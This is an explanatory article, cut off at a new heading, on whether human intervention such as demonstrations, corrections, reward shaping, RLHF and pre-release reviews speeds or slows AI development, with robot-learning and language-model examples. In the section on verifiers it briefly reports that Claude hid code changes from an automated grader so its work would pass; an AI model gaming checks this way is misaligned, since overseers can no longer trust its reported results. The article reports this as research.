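# Does human intervention speed up or slow down AI development?

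## What counts as human intervention, and what does "faster" mean?

Human intervention in AI development is any act by which people change what a system learns from, what it does during training, or what they let it become. These acts range from steering a robot arm back on course to holding back a finished model for months. Some help a system learn sooner, while others protect equipment, users or the public and may take extra time. Whether an intervention speeds up development also depends on whether one measures attempts, computer time, working hours or calendar days.

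A robot experiment at Stanford University shows how far these counts can differ. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on precise tasks, such as routing a cable through clips. An operator placed the objects before each attempt, watched the arm, and took over when it went wrong. One session of 200 attempts took the operator about 5.2 hours but produced only 104 minutes of recorded robot motion, because the recording leaves out the resets, the placing of objects and the operator's pauses.

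Practice without a person correcting the arm can also be slow, because it may take many hours of robot time. Ankile and colleagues list how much training other groups have reported. HiL-SERL, a method in which a person corrects the arm during training, needed 20 human examples and 1.25 hours of robot time for a cable-clipping task. RL-100, which uses no corrections during training, needed 1,890 attempts and 31.5 hours for a task with an orange juicer. The tasks, the robots and the ways of counting time differ too much for a ranking, as Ankile and colleagues warn. Still, the figures show why a laboratory might pay for a day of an operator's time.

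### How developers build a system, and where people can act

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several overlapping stages in developing the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, from data collection to monitoring after release. People first gather and filter the data, and the model cannot learn from anything they leave out at this stage. For its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model, for example, Anthropic (2026) used public, private and machine-generated data, removed duplicates, and sorted the material with classifiers.

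In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict text from an immense body of examples, which takes large amounts of computation. People seldom handle individual examples at this stage, though they can change the mix of data, restart a run or abandon it. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often written or labelled by people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning take large amounts of human labour, so an hour of a person's work has a different effect at each stage.

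Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to get higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the system's outputs, developers use the comparisons to train a model to predict which outputs people prefer, and that model scores the system's new outputs. Developers often group fine-tuning and RL together as post-training.

Testing and release come next, when people decide what the public gets. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 with automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. For the more capable Opus 5.5, it chose broader safeguards, which also limit access to some biology research abilities that could be used for good or harm. Such decisions affect how soon people can use a model and who can use it, but not how fast it learned.

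### The basic terms, with one example

Suppose a robot arm has to push a USB connector into a port. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its next action: it takes in camera images and the position of the arm, and returns a small movement. The *reward* is the number that tells the system how well it did. For this task it can be 1 when the connector is fully in and 0 at every other step. RL adjusts the policy, written π, to raise the expected total reward over an attempt:

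$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on this task with γ at 0.97 in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. An insertion at step 50 is then worth about 0.22, and one at step 100 about 0.05. Training therefore favours quick insertions, although the reward itself has no term for speed.

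An untrained policy hardly ever gets the connector in, so it hardly ever receives the reward of 1 that it could learn from. It has to *explore*, that is, try actions with uncertain results to learn from them. Exploration uses up attempts and can damage the connector. A *demonstration*, a recorded example of a person doing the task, shows the system which actions succeed. In a *correction*, a person takes over or replaces an action while the system is learning. If the arm drops an object and the operator picks it up again, the correction shows how to recover from the mistake, while a full demonstration from the same starting position shows how to avoid it.

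A *verifier* automatically checks whether a result is right. For the USB task, Chen, Zou and colleagues (*Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise success, whereas Liu and colleagues had people mark successes by hand. For code, a verifier is often a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works as intended. With a verifier, people don't have to judge every attempt, but someone has to build it, and a policy can learn to exploit its gaps. Anthropic reports that in some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass.

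### Four kinds of intervention

*Guiding* gives the system information about what to try. It includes demonstrations and reward shaping, which gives extra reward for progress towards the goal (in the USB example, for bringing the connector closer to the port). *Correcting* changes behaviour already under way, as when an operator takes the controls or a reviewer marks an answer down. Both give the system knowledge during training that it would otherwise have to find by itself. Good knowledge reduces the number of attempts the system needs, but the system may have to unlearn knowledge that is poor or inconsistent.

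*Stopping* ends an attempt, a training run or a whole line of work. Early termination, which ends an attempt as soon as the arm reaches an undesired state, saves the time the rest of the attempt would have taken but loses whatever the system would have learned from it. *Delaying or reviewing* postpones the next step until people have checked the last one. The system learns nothing from the review itself, so a review can save time only by finding faults.

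One act can belong to two of these kinds. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme in which people can alter what a learner observes, which of its actions take effect, and what reward it gets. In one example, the learner moves around a simulated grid with pits of lava. When it tries to step into a pit, a person blocks the move and returns a reward of −200 or lower. The block stops the action, and the penalty corrects the policy. The learner's data don't show whether the penalty came from a person or from the grid itself.

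### What to count

RL researchers most often measure speed by the number of attempts, or single steps, that a system needs to reach a given level of skill. A system that needs few has high sample efficiency. Computation is measured separately, because a developer can train many times on the same attempts. Speed can also be measured in human hours, which include preparing and watching as well as intervening, or in calendar time, which includes nights and waiting. The last measure is the time until a system is fit to use, including testing, repairs and safeguards.

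Robotics researchers long reported mainly the first of these. Johns (2021), in *Back to Reality for Imitation Learning*, checked 19 papers from a 2020 robot-learning conference and found that none measured success against clock time or human time. He argued that the two measures matter to different buyers. A factory engineer may want the robot working as soon as possible, even if it needs constant supervision, while a household would rather have a robot that takes longer but needs less of people's time. For simulated tests, where resetting the scene takes no effort, Johns proposed adding a fixed time penalty for every reset that would need a person in reality.

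Papers now report time more often, but human hours remain easy to undercount. Chen and colleagues measure both the time to reach full success and the frequency of outside guidance per attempt. Frequency is a poor measure of how long a person has to be present. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), interventions became rare by the third round of training, but a person still had to monitor the robot constantly. In the cable task at Stanford, people controlled the arm in roughly half of the recorded training frames. Counting only those frames would miss the time the operator spent watching during the other half, as well as all the time spent on resets.

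Human time and calendar time can even move in opposite directions. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) compares two ways of obtaining training examples for a robot. An operator recorded 150 demonstrations by remote control in about two hours. A computer generated 2,000 episodes from a short video and a scan, which took about one minute of human time and 2.5 hours from start to finish. The generated batch arrived half an hour later and was thirteen times as large, and it left the operator free for nearly all of that time. (Both methods also needed the same 30 minutes of robot setup.)

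The following numbers are invented. They compare a robot that practises alone with one that a person corrects, assuming that both reach the same skill, a computer runs throughout training, and setup costs the same.

| Measure | Robot practises alone | Person corrects the robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Time per attempt, with reset | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes |
| Computer time, one task | 17 hours | 5 hours |
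| Calendar time, one task | 17 hours | 5 hours |
| Human hours, one task | 0 | 5 |
| Human hours, ten tasks | 0 | 50 |
| Calendar time for ten tasks, with ten robots and one person | 17 hours | 10 working days |

For a single task, correction does better on every measure except human hours. With ten tasks, it also takes more calendar time. Ten robots practising alone side by side can finish within a day, whereas one person who can manage one five-hour session a day needs two working weeks. Chen and colleagues describe the same bottleneck in real laboratories, where each robot under correction needs its own supervisor, and supervisors become slower and less accurate as they tire over long sessions.

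Reviews call for a different sum. Suppose a finished system has a serious fault with probability p. A review takes d days and, for simplicity, finds every fault. Repair takes R days before release and L days afterwards, when the developer also has to withdraw the system. Without a review the expected delay is pL; with one it is d + pR. The review brings a fit system sooner when

$$d < p\,(L-R)$$

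If a review takes two days, an early repair four days and a late repair sixteen, then a one-in-four chance of a fault gives an expected delay of three days with the review and four without it. If the chance is one in ten, the review slows development, because the expected delay is 2.4 days with it and 1.6 without it. These figures count only time, and a developer may still want the review at one in ten if the fault could injure someone.

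### One run, one developer, the whole field

The ten-robot example moves from one scale to another. For a single training run, we compare two ways of bringing one system to the same level of skill. A developer, however, shares people and computers across projects, so an expert who speeds up one run is unavailable for the next. Similarly, stopping a run may set back the team that started it but help the company, if the computers are put to better use.

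At the scale of the whole field, "faster" means that someone has a capable and usable system sooner. A company that pauses training delays its own next model. The field may lose less time than the company if rivals carry on, or more if they pause too. Results from one scale therefore do not carry over to another without further evidence. For example, finding that a robot learns in a third of the time when people correct it does not show whether a month's pause at a large laboratory is worthwhile.

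### Is there such a thing as no intervention?

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that RL always has people in the loop. RL has a reputation as learning without people because the system improves through its own trial and error. In their account, people define the problem and the reward during development, give feedback or demonstrations during learning, judge whether the system is ready during evaluation, and decide where to use it during deployment. Poor evaluation results can send the project back to an earlier phase.

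In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) responds to the best-known opposing idea, that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities AI research studies. He argues that even if this is true, people currently write the reward. He also claims that ignoring what people already know typically slows learning significantly.

The argument is sound, but it uses the term very broadly. If writing a reward function puts a person in the loop, then every project qualifies, and the label doesn't help predict whether an extra hour of correction would help. Taylor also separates the decisions people must make before any learning can start, such as which algorithm to use and whether to build a simulator, from "human-accelerated learning", the optional help people may add. This distinction is more useful here because only the optional help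 can be switched on and off in an experiment.

Recent attempts to automate that optional part still relied on human input. Chen and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with an AI model that proposes corrections, and report no human intervention during training. Their system still uses expert demonstrations to detect when the arm has strayed, and a library of movements that the researchers defined. Liu and colleagues also automated the corrections, after studying the situations where people had needed to step in. Their method relies on one human demonstration, two recovery points chosen along it, and rewards that people annotate. Their baseline, SERL, uses no interventions but started from 20 human demonstrations.

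## How can human guidance speed up learning?

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained system may practise for a very long time before it gets one. People can shorten this time by showing the system what to do, ruling out bad actions, rewarding progress along the way, or choosing the better of two attempts. The time saved depends largely on how likely the system was to succeed by luck.

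### Why trial and error can fail

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct button presses, with two buttons to choose from each time. Only one of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences works, so a learner that presses at random needs about a million attempts on average. It gets a reward of 0 whether 19 presses were correct or none were, so it can't tell when it is close. Keeping a list of failed sequences would halve the average, but at one minute per attempt the search would still take about a year.

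One demonstration gives the learner all 20 correct actions. If it can repeat them and the combination stays the same, the lock opens on the next attempt. The advantage grows quickly with the length of the task. Ten more steps add ten actions to the demonstration but multiply the number of random attempts needed by about a thousand.

Most real tasks are easier to solve by chance. If a thousand of the million sequences opened the lock, random search would need only about a thousand attempts, which is few for a fast simulation but a lot for a real robot. But some simulated tasks are nearly as hard as the lock. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) tried to train a two-link pendulum to swing itself up within 200 steps. A policy with random initial settings hardly ever got a reward, and ordinary RL failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials. A learner that could consult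 an expert during training ended up 5.8% better than the expert.

A person can also help without knowing the full solution. If someone knows which button is wrong at five of the lock's 20 steps, only 15 steps are left to guess, and random search needs about 33,000 attempts instead of a million. An imperfect adviser may rule out the right action, but Abel and colleagues give a rule that prevents this. Suppose the adviser's estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most β. The adviser then blocks only the actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the highest one. The best action is never blocked, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. Every remaining action is at most 4β worse than the best. An adviser with only a rough idea of the task has a large β, so they can block very few actions.

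Abel and colleagues used programs instead of human advisers in their experiments. They explain that a real person would have had a huge amount of work and could have slowed training unacceptably.

### How copying errors build up

The lock opens with the same 20 presses every time, but a robot or a racing car rarely starts from exactly the same position twice, so the learner needs a policy that picks a suitable action in each new situation. The simplest way to get one from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation.

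Small errors can add up under this method. As soon as the policy makes a mistake, it may find itself somewhere the expert never went, with no example to follow, and make more mistakes there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast the damage can grow. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

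$$\text{extra cost of copying}\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon$$

A simple example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the policy makes a mistake once in a thousand steps in familiar situations, and gets every step after its first mistake wrong. It then averages about 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task. The longer task gives it twice as many chances to make a first mistake, and leaves more steps to get wrong afterwards. If each mistake led to only three wrong steps, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6.

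Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to bring the growth down to this second kind. The expert first gives some demonstrations, and the policy trains on them. Then the policy performs the task itself, while the expert states the right action for each situation it reaches. The policy trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds the best policy satisfies

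$$\text{extra cost with DAgger}\;\le\;uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the expert has to provide answers in each round.

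Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, where a person steered a kart round a track floating in space. The policy that copied the person's laps kept falling off, however many laps it trained on. The laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from the edge. With DAgger, the policy drove one lap per round and the person provided the correct steering. It almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. Those 15 laps amount to about 50 minutes of driving, at five steering decisions a second and about 1,000 decisions a lap.

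In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of how to get away, and DAgger collected those examples.

This game also gave an early sign that too much help from an expert can slow learning. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the actions during data collection, with a probability that shrank each round. When the probability halved each round, Mario travelled 3,030 units per stage on average, slightly further than the 2,980 he travelled when the expert gave up control after the first round. When it fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower, and performance was still improving when the experiment ended after 20 rounds. A learner needs training data that includes its own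 mistakes, and it makes fewer of them while the expert is playing.

DAgger is also awkward for people. They struggle to say how they would steer a vehicle while something else is steering it, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so useful corrections become even harder to give. Many robotics researchers now let the person decide when to take over and hand back control.

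### When plain copying is enough

For more than a decade, the standard theoretical argument for asking an expert questions during training was that the learner's error would grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, whereas with copying it could grow with T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that copying can also achieve linear growth if the learner uses one policy for every step, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner's candidate policies include one that matches the expert.

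An example makes the reason clearer. Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate policies and 100 complete demonstrations. It discards every candidate that would have acted differently from the expert at any point. A candidate that departs from the expert in 10% of attempts has a chance of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, of surviving all the demonstrations. Even with a thousand such candidates, the chance that any of them survives is under 3%. The learner can therefore be fairly sure of matching the expert from start to finish in at least 90% of attempts, whether an attempt lasts 50 steps or 5,000. In the rest it loses at most the reward of a whole attempt. With M candidates and n demonstrations, the loss grows roughly as

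$$\frac{T\,\ln M}{n}$$

Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on copying without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not need more demonstrations once they scaled the rewards so that long and short tasks counted equally. They still expect that asking an expert questions will help in practice, but consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to show how.

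A policy can match an expert's actions exactly only when the set of actions is limited. It can press the same button as the expert, for example, but it cannot reproduce a steering angle to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that copying errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out, if the policy responds smoothly and predictably to what it observes. The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations don't let the learner distinguish, and any simple policy that copies the expert well enough makes at least one of them unstable. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid the problem.

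The result describes the worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it. One is to record more varied demonstrations, so that the policy has examples on all sides of the ideal path. Another, common in robotics, is *action chunking*, in which the policy carries out several actions at a time. Because it responds less often to its own small deviations, a stable system has time to damp them. In a simulation the team designed to make copying hard, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the build-up of errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent errors from growing exponentially.

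The theory and the kart experiment both suggest that, once a policy knows the ideal path, a laboratory with a few hours of an operator's time will gain little from recording another perfect run. Examples of getting back onto the path are more useful because they can remove the errors that end attempts.

### How much faster than reinforcement learning?

The lock example suggests that an expert can save an exponential number of attempts. Sun and colleagues prove this for a similar task. The learner starts at the root of a tree, goes left or right at every fork, and receives a penalty only at the end of a branch. They measure speed by *regret*, the total extra penalty over N attempts compared with always taking the best route. In a tree with S positions, the expected regret of any RL method grows at least as fast as √(SN). With an expert, it can stay within a multiple of ln S, however large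 N becomes.

With 20 forks, the tree has about 2.1 million positions (S), so the square root of S is about 1,450, while ln S is about 15. The gap arises because the learner can find out, at each fork, the lowest expected cost it could achieve after going left and after going right. If the left value is lower at the first fork, the learner never has to explore the right half of the tree. Repeating this comparison at all 20 forks leads it to the best branch.

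The proof needs an expert who always acts optimally and can state these expected costs exactly, whereas a demonstration reveals only which action the expert chose. When the expert's answers are noisy but right on average, regret does grow with the number of attempts, though it still depends only on the logarithm of the size of the tree. For discrete tasks in general, the advantage is smaller. Sun and colleagues' guarantee beats that of a near-optimal RL method by a factor of about √(HAS), where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions and S the number of states. This factor is polynomial, so as tasks get longer it grows far more slowly than the number of branches in the tree.

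Their experiments also show a large benefit when good answers are available. One task was to work out the structure of handwritten algebra from images, with only 400 sets of equations for training and testing. The learner that used the expert's costs placed 92% of the symbols correctly, compared with 81% for copying the expert's choices and 26% for RL without an expert. However, the expert here was a program with access to the correct answers, and in the robot simulations it was a previously trained policy. A person can often say which action is best, but can hardly put an exact number on the future cost of every alternative. The results therefore show how much good information helps a learner, but not what it would take to get that information from people.

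### Rewarding progress

Someone who cannot do a task, and so cannot demonstrate it, may still recognise progress. If the lock clicked after every correct press, a learner would make at most one wrong guess per step, or 20 in all. *Reward shaping* adds similar signals of progress to a task that lacks them.

Human guidance can also teach the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to keep its balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

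*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses a small example to show how bonuses for progress can lead an agent riding a bicycle to circle instead of reaching its goal. Each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and every step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A loop of two steps towards the goal and two away from it adds 6 points in bonuses and subtracts 4 for the steps, a net gain of 2. After 51 laps, the agent has gained more than the 100 points for reaching the goal, and it can keep gaining points by circling.

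Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes this incentive. The designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), a number that is higher the better the state seems. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. If each step towards the goal raises the potential by 3, each step away lowers it by 3. The bonuses around the loop are then 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0. The four steps still cost 4, so every lap loses 4 instead of gaining 2.

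The same cancellation works for any route and any discount factor. In the sum of the discounted extra rewards over an attempt, the potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ(s₀), minus the potential of the starting state, remains. Without discounting, the designer also has to set the potential of the final state to 0. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every plan from a given state by the same amount, so a plan that was best before is still best.

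Even when the best policy stays the same, whether learning gets faster depends on the potential. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, meaning the total reward that the best policy would earn from there, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train anything. In practice, designers have to use a rough estimate. Klassen describes a grid in which each move succeeds 80% of the time, so the estimated number of steps to the goal is the distance divided by 0.8, and the potential is minus that number.

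Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common RL methods, adding potential-based shaping rewards has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the first estimate of each state's value. The shaping therefore gives the learner a first guess, which reduces the exploration it needs if the guess is good. A poor guess, such as one based on straight-line distance when a wall blocks the path, sends the learner to the wrong place until it has enough experience to correct it.

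### Learning from comparisons

Distance is easy to measure, but nobody has a formula for how good a summary is or how helpful an answer is. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such choices into a reward.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed how to do this with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a system attempting a task and chooses the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each clip a score r so that the scores predict the choices:

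$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If A scores three points more, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn high scores, while people compare new clips of its latest behaviour to keep the reward model accurate.

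The reward model saves human effort by scoring attempts that nobody has watched. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's experience. On a set of simulated robot tasks, learners trained with 700 comparisons came close to the results of RL with the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. Giving the feedback took people between 30 minutes and five hours, depending on the task. In under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, though the researchers had no ready-made reward for it.

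One four-legged robot learned better from human choices than from choices computed from the true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved to be useful reward shaping. The true reward's own simple bonus for staying upright helped less.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text fluently but often failed to follow instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which were used to train the model. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request. A single ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons for training the reward model. Finally, OpenAI used RL to train the model to produce answers that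 the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on the examples.

On requests from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

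These preferences are for answers to everyday requests. They mean that the small model was more usable, which is what the customers needed, but not that it knew more than the large one. RLHF can also weaken a model's abilities on other tasks. Still, if speed means the time until people have a usable system, a modest amount of human judgement did more here than a hundredfold increase in size.

### How much of the feedback still comes from people?

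Human comparisons are slow and expensive by the standards of machine learning, so developers soon looked for substitutes. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model use a list of written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, but still used human comparisons for helpfulness. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback. In text summarisation, a model trained on AI judgements beat the starting model 71% of the time and one trained on human judgements beat it 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

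By 2025, a leading model could go through most of its post-training with few new human comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a Chinese developer trained its R1 model. For mathematics and code, automatic checks provided the reward. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and an earlier DeepSeek model chose the better answer in each pair. People still contributed, for example by helping to prepare the examples of reasoning for the first stage of fine-tuning.

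AI judges replace human ones less well for some requests than for others. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to decide whether a person or an AI judge should compare each pair of answers. Combining the two sources produced better reward models than using either alone. Human judgement helped most with requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Large developers seldom publish how many of their comparisons come from people, so we cannot tell how far the industry as a whole has moved towards AI judges.

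Counting labels can also understate how much people contribute. People wrote the principles in *Constitutional AI*, and the AI judges learned from human writing and, in many cases, from earlier human comparisons. An hour writing good principles can now affect far more training examples than an hour choosing between answers.

### Did RLHF speed up the whole field?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as safety research, because its developers wanted a way to train systems on goals that are hard to write down. RLHF also made language models much easier to sell, and some people who worry about AI risk came to believe that the research had sped up development of the systems they were worried about.

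Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF had so far added little to AI companies' income, because training on good examples worked nearly as well and simpler fixes could deal with the most obvious faults. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but thought other researchers would have developed it by then anyway. He also thought that any delay from holding it back would be partly temporary, because people would underestimate their models, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they found out what the models could do.

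Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In the comments on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT's success was drawing large sums of money into AI and that RLHF had played an important part in that success. Retzlaff and colleagues likewise call learning from human feedback one of the key techniques behind ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that a ChatGPT trained only on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect.

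The disagreement is therefore mostly about a product that nobody released. In the InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred models trained with RL to models of the same size trained only on examples, but the ratings cannot show whether the difference would have mattered to the public. OpenAI had been selling a model without RL, text-davinci-002, for months before ChatGPT. According to the company's list of models, OpenAI trained it on human-written examples and on outputs that people had rated highly. It attracted far less attention than ChatGPT, which may favour the critics, but ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window, and either could account for much of its success.

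Christiano claims that others would have developed RLHF without the original research. If another laboratory would have done so a year later, the research brought the method forward by a year at most. It brought capable systems forward by less, because companies could have spent that year training models on examples and putting more effort into larger models.

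## What happens when a person corrects a system while it learns?

Unlike people who compare a chatbot's finished answers, a robot's supervisor can step in halfway through an attempt, steer the arm out of trouble and hand back control. The robot then succeeds at something it might not have managed alone for hours, but someone has to watch it practise. How much training time this saves depends on how the learning method uses the correction, and real corrections are often worse than the methods assume.

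### One takeover, step by step

Many recent robot-learning systems build on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Before training starts, an operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the researchers train a classifier to recognise success. The robot earns a reward only when it succeeds.

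Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket and gets stuck against the rim. The operator moves a SpaceMouse, a knob for steering in three dimensions, and the arm follows the operator instead of the policy. The operator lifts the plug, lines it up and lets go of the knob, and the policy takes over again. For every step, the system stores the camera images, the action, the reward and the images that followed. It also saves the steps under human control in a second store with the demonstrations, as Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++*.

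Training happens while the robot practices. The learning program draws half of every batch from each store, so examples of success stay common even while the robot nearly always fails. If the first store held 45,000 steps and the second 5,000, a random draw from the two combined would take only a tenth of its examples from the second.

The program trains two networks, the policy and a *critic*. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after action a in situation s. Each update moves the estimate towards

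$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The program then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. When the plug goes in, the estimate for the last step rises first. Later updates raise the estimate for the step before it, and so on back to the point where the plug was stuck. One rescue can therefore improve the robot's behaviour along the whole route from the rim into the socket.

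Luo, Xu and colleagues report near-perfect success on almost all their tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The tasks included flipping an object in a pan, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Policies trained only to imitate people, using the same amount of human data, succeeded about half as often and took 1.8 times as long per attempt.

That comparison shows how much trial and error adds to human examples, but not how much the corrections contribute. Liu and colleagues isolate the corrections better by giving HIL-SERL the same number of demonstrations as SERL, its predecessor without corrections. With corrections, the robot learned to insert a plug without fail in 8 minutes and to open a drawer in 45 minutes. With the same training time, SERL failed all 50 test attempts at each task.

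### Copy it, avoid it, or explore near it

The simplest way to use a correction is to copy it. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, trains the policy to repeat the person's actions. This works well if those actions are good. But *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

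One method treats a human takeover as a sign that the preceding action was bad, giving that action a reward of −1 and every other action 0. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a course of action always ends in a takeover. The critic then values the last action before the takeover at −1 and an action ten steps earlier at about −0.35. An action that avoids the takeover is worth 0, so the policy learns to choose it. The operator only has to recognise that something is going wrong, even without knowing the best response, and nobody has to write a reward for the task.

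Luo, Dong and colleagues tested this method on simulated walking robots, a simulated hand and a real robot arm. They report that it did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, with a larger advantage when the expert was poor. The method depends on people intervening more often after bad actions than after good ones. If a tired operator misses a mistake, the system receives a reward of 0 for it, the highest available.

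*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) combines both uses in a method called PVP4Real. When a person takes over, training moves the critic's estimate towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the robot was about to take, with no other reward. The critic's ordinary updates then spread these values to related situations, and a further term moves the policy directly towards the person's action.

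With this method, a wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor from camera images alone. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. In 20 trials of each skill, the robot drove straight and made emergency stops every time, avoided fixed obstacles 85% of the time and avoided people 90% of the time. A policy that copied a similar amount of human driving drove straight 25% of the time and avoided people 45% of the time. A four-legged robot learned to follow a person and kept up through sharp turns in all 20 trials, although its training included no such turns, while the copying policy lost the person every time.

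Peng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning only in a driving simulator. There, standard methods learned hardly anything in 40,000 steps, while learners with a supervisor made good progress. But the supervisor was a program that had needed 20 million steps of training. A human supervisor would not need extra training for a task people can already do, such as driving down a corridor.

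A system can also treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. It then tries actions like the person's more often, but it can drop them if they don't lead to the reward. Whether this works better than copying the correction depends on how good the corrections are.

### How people really intervene

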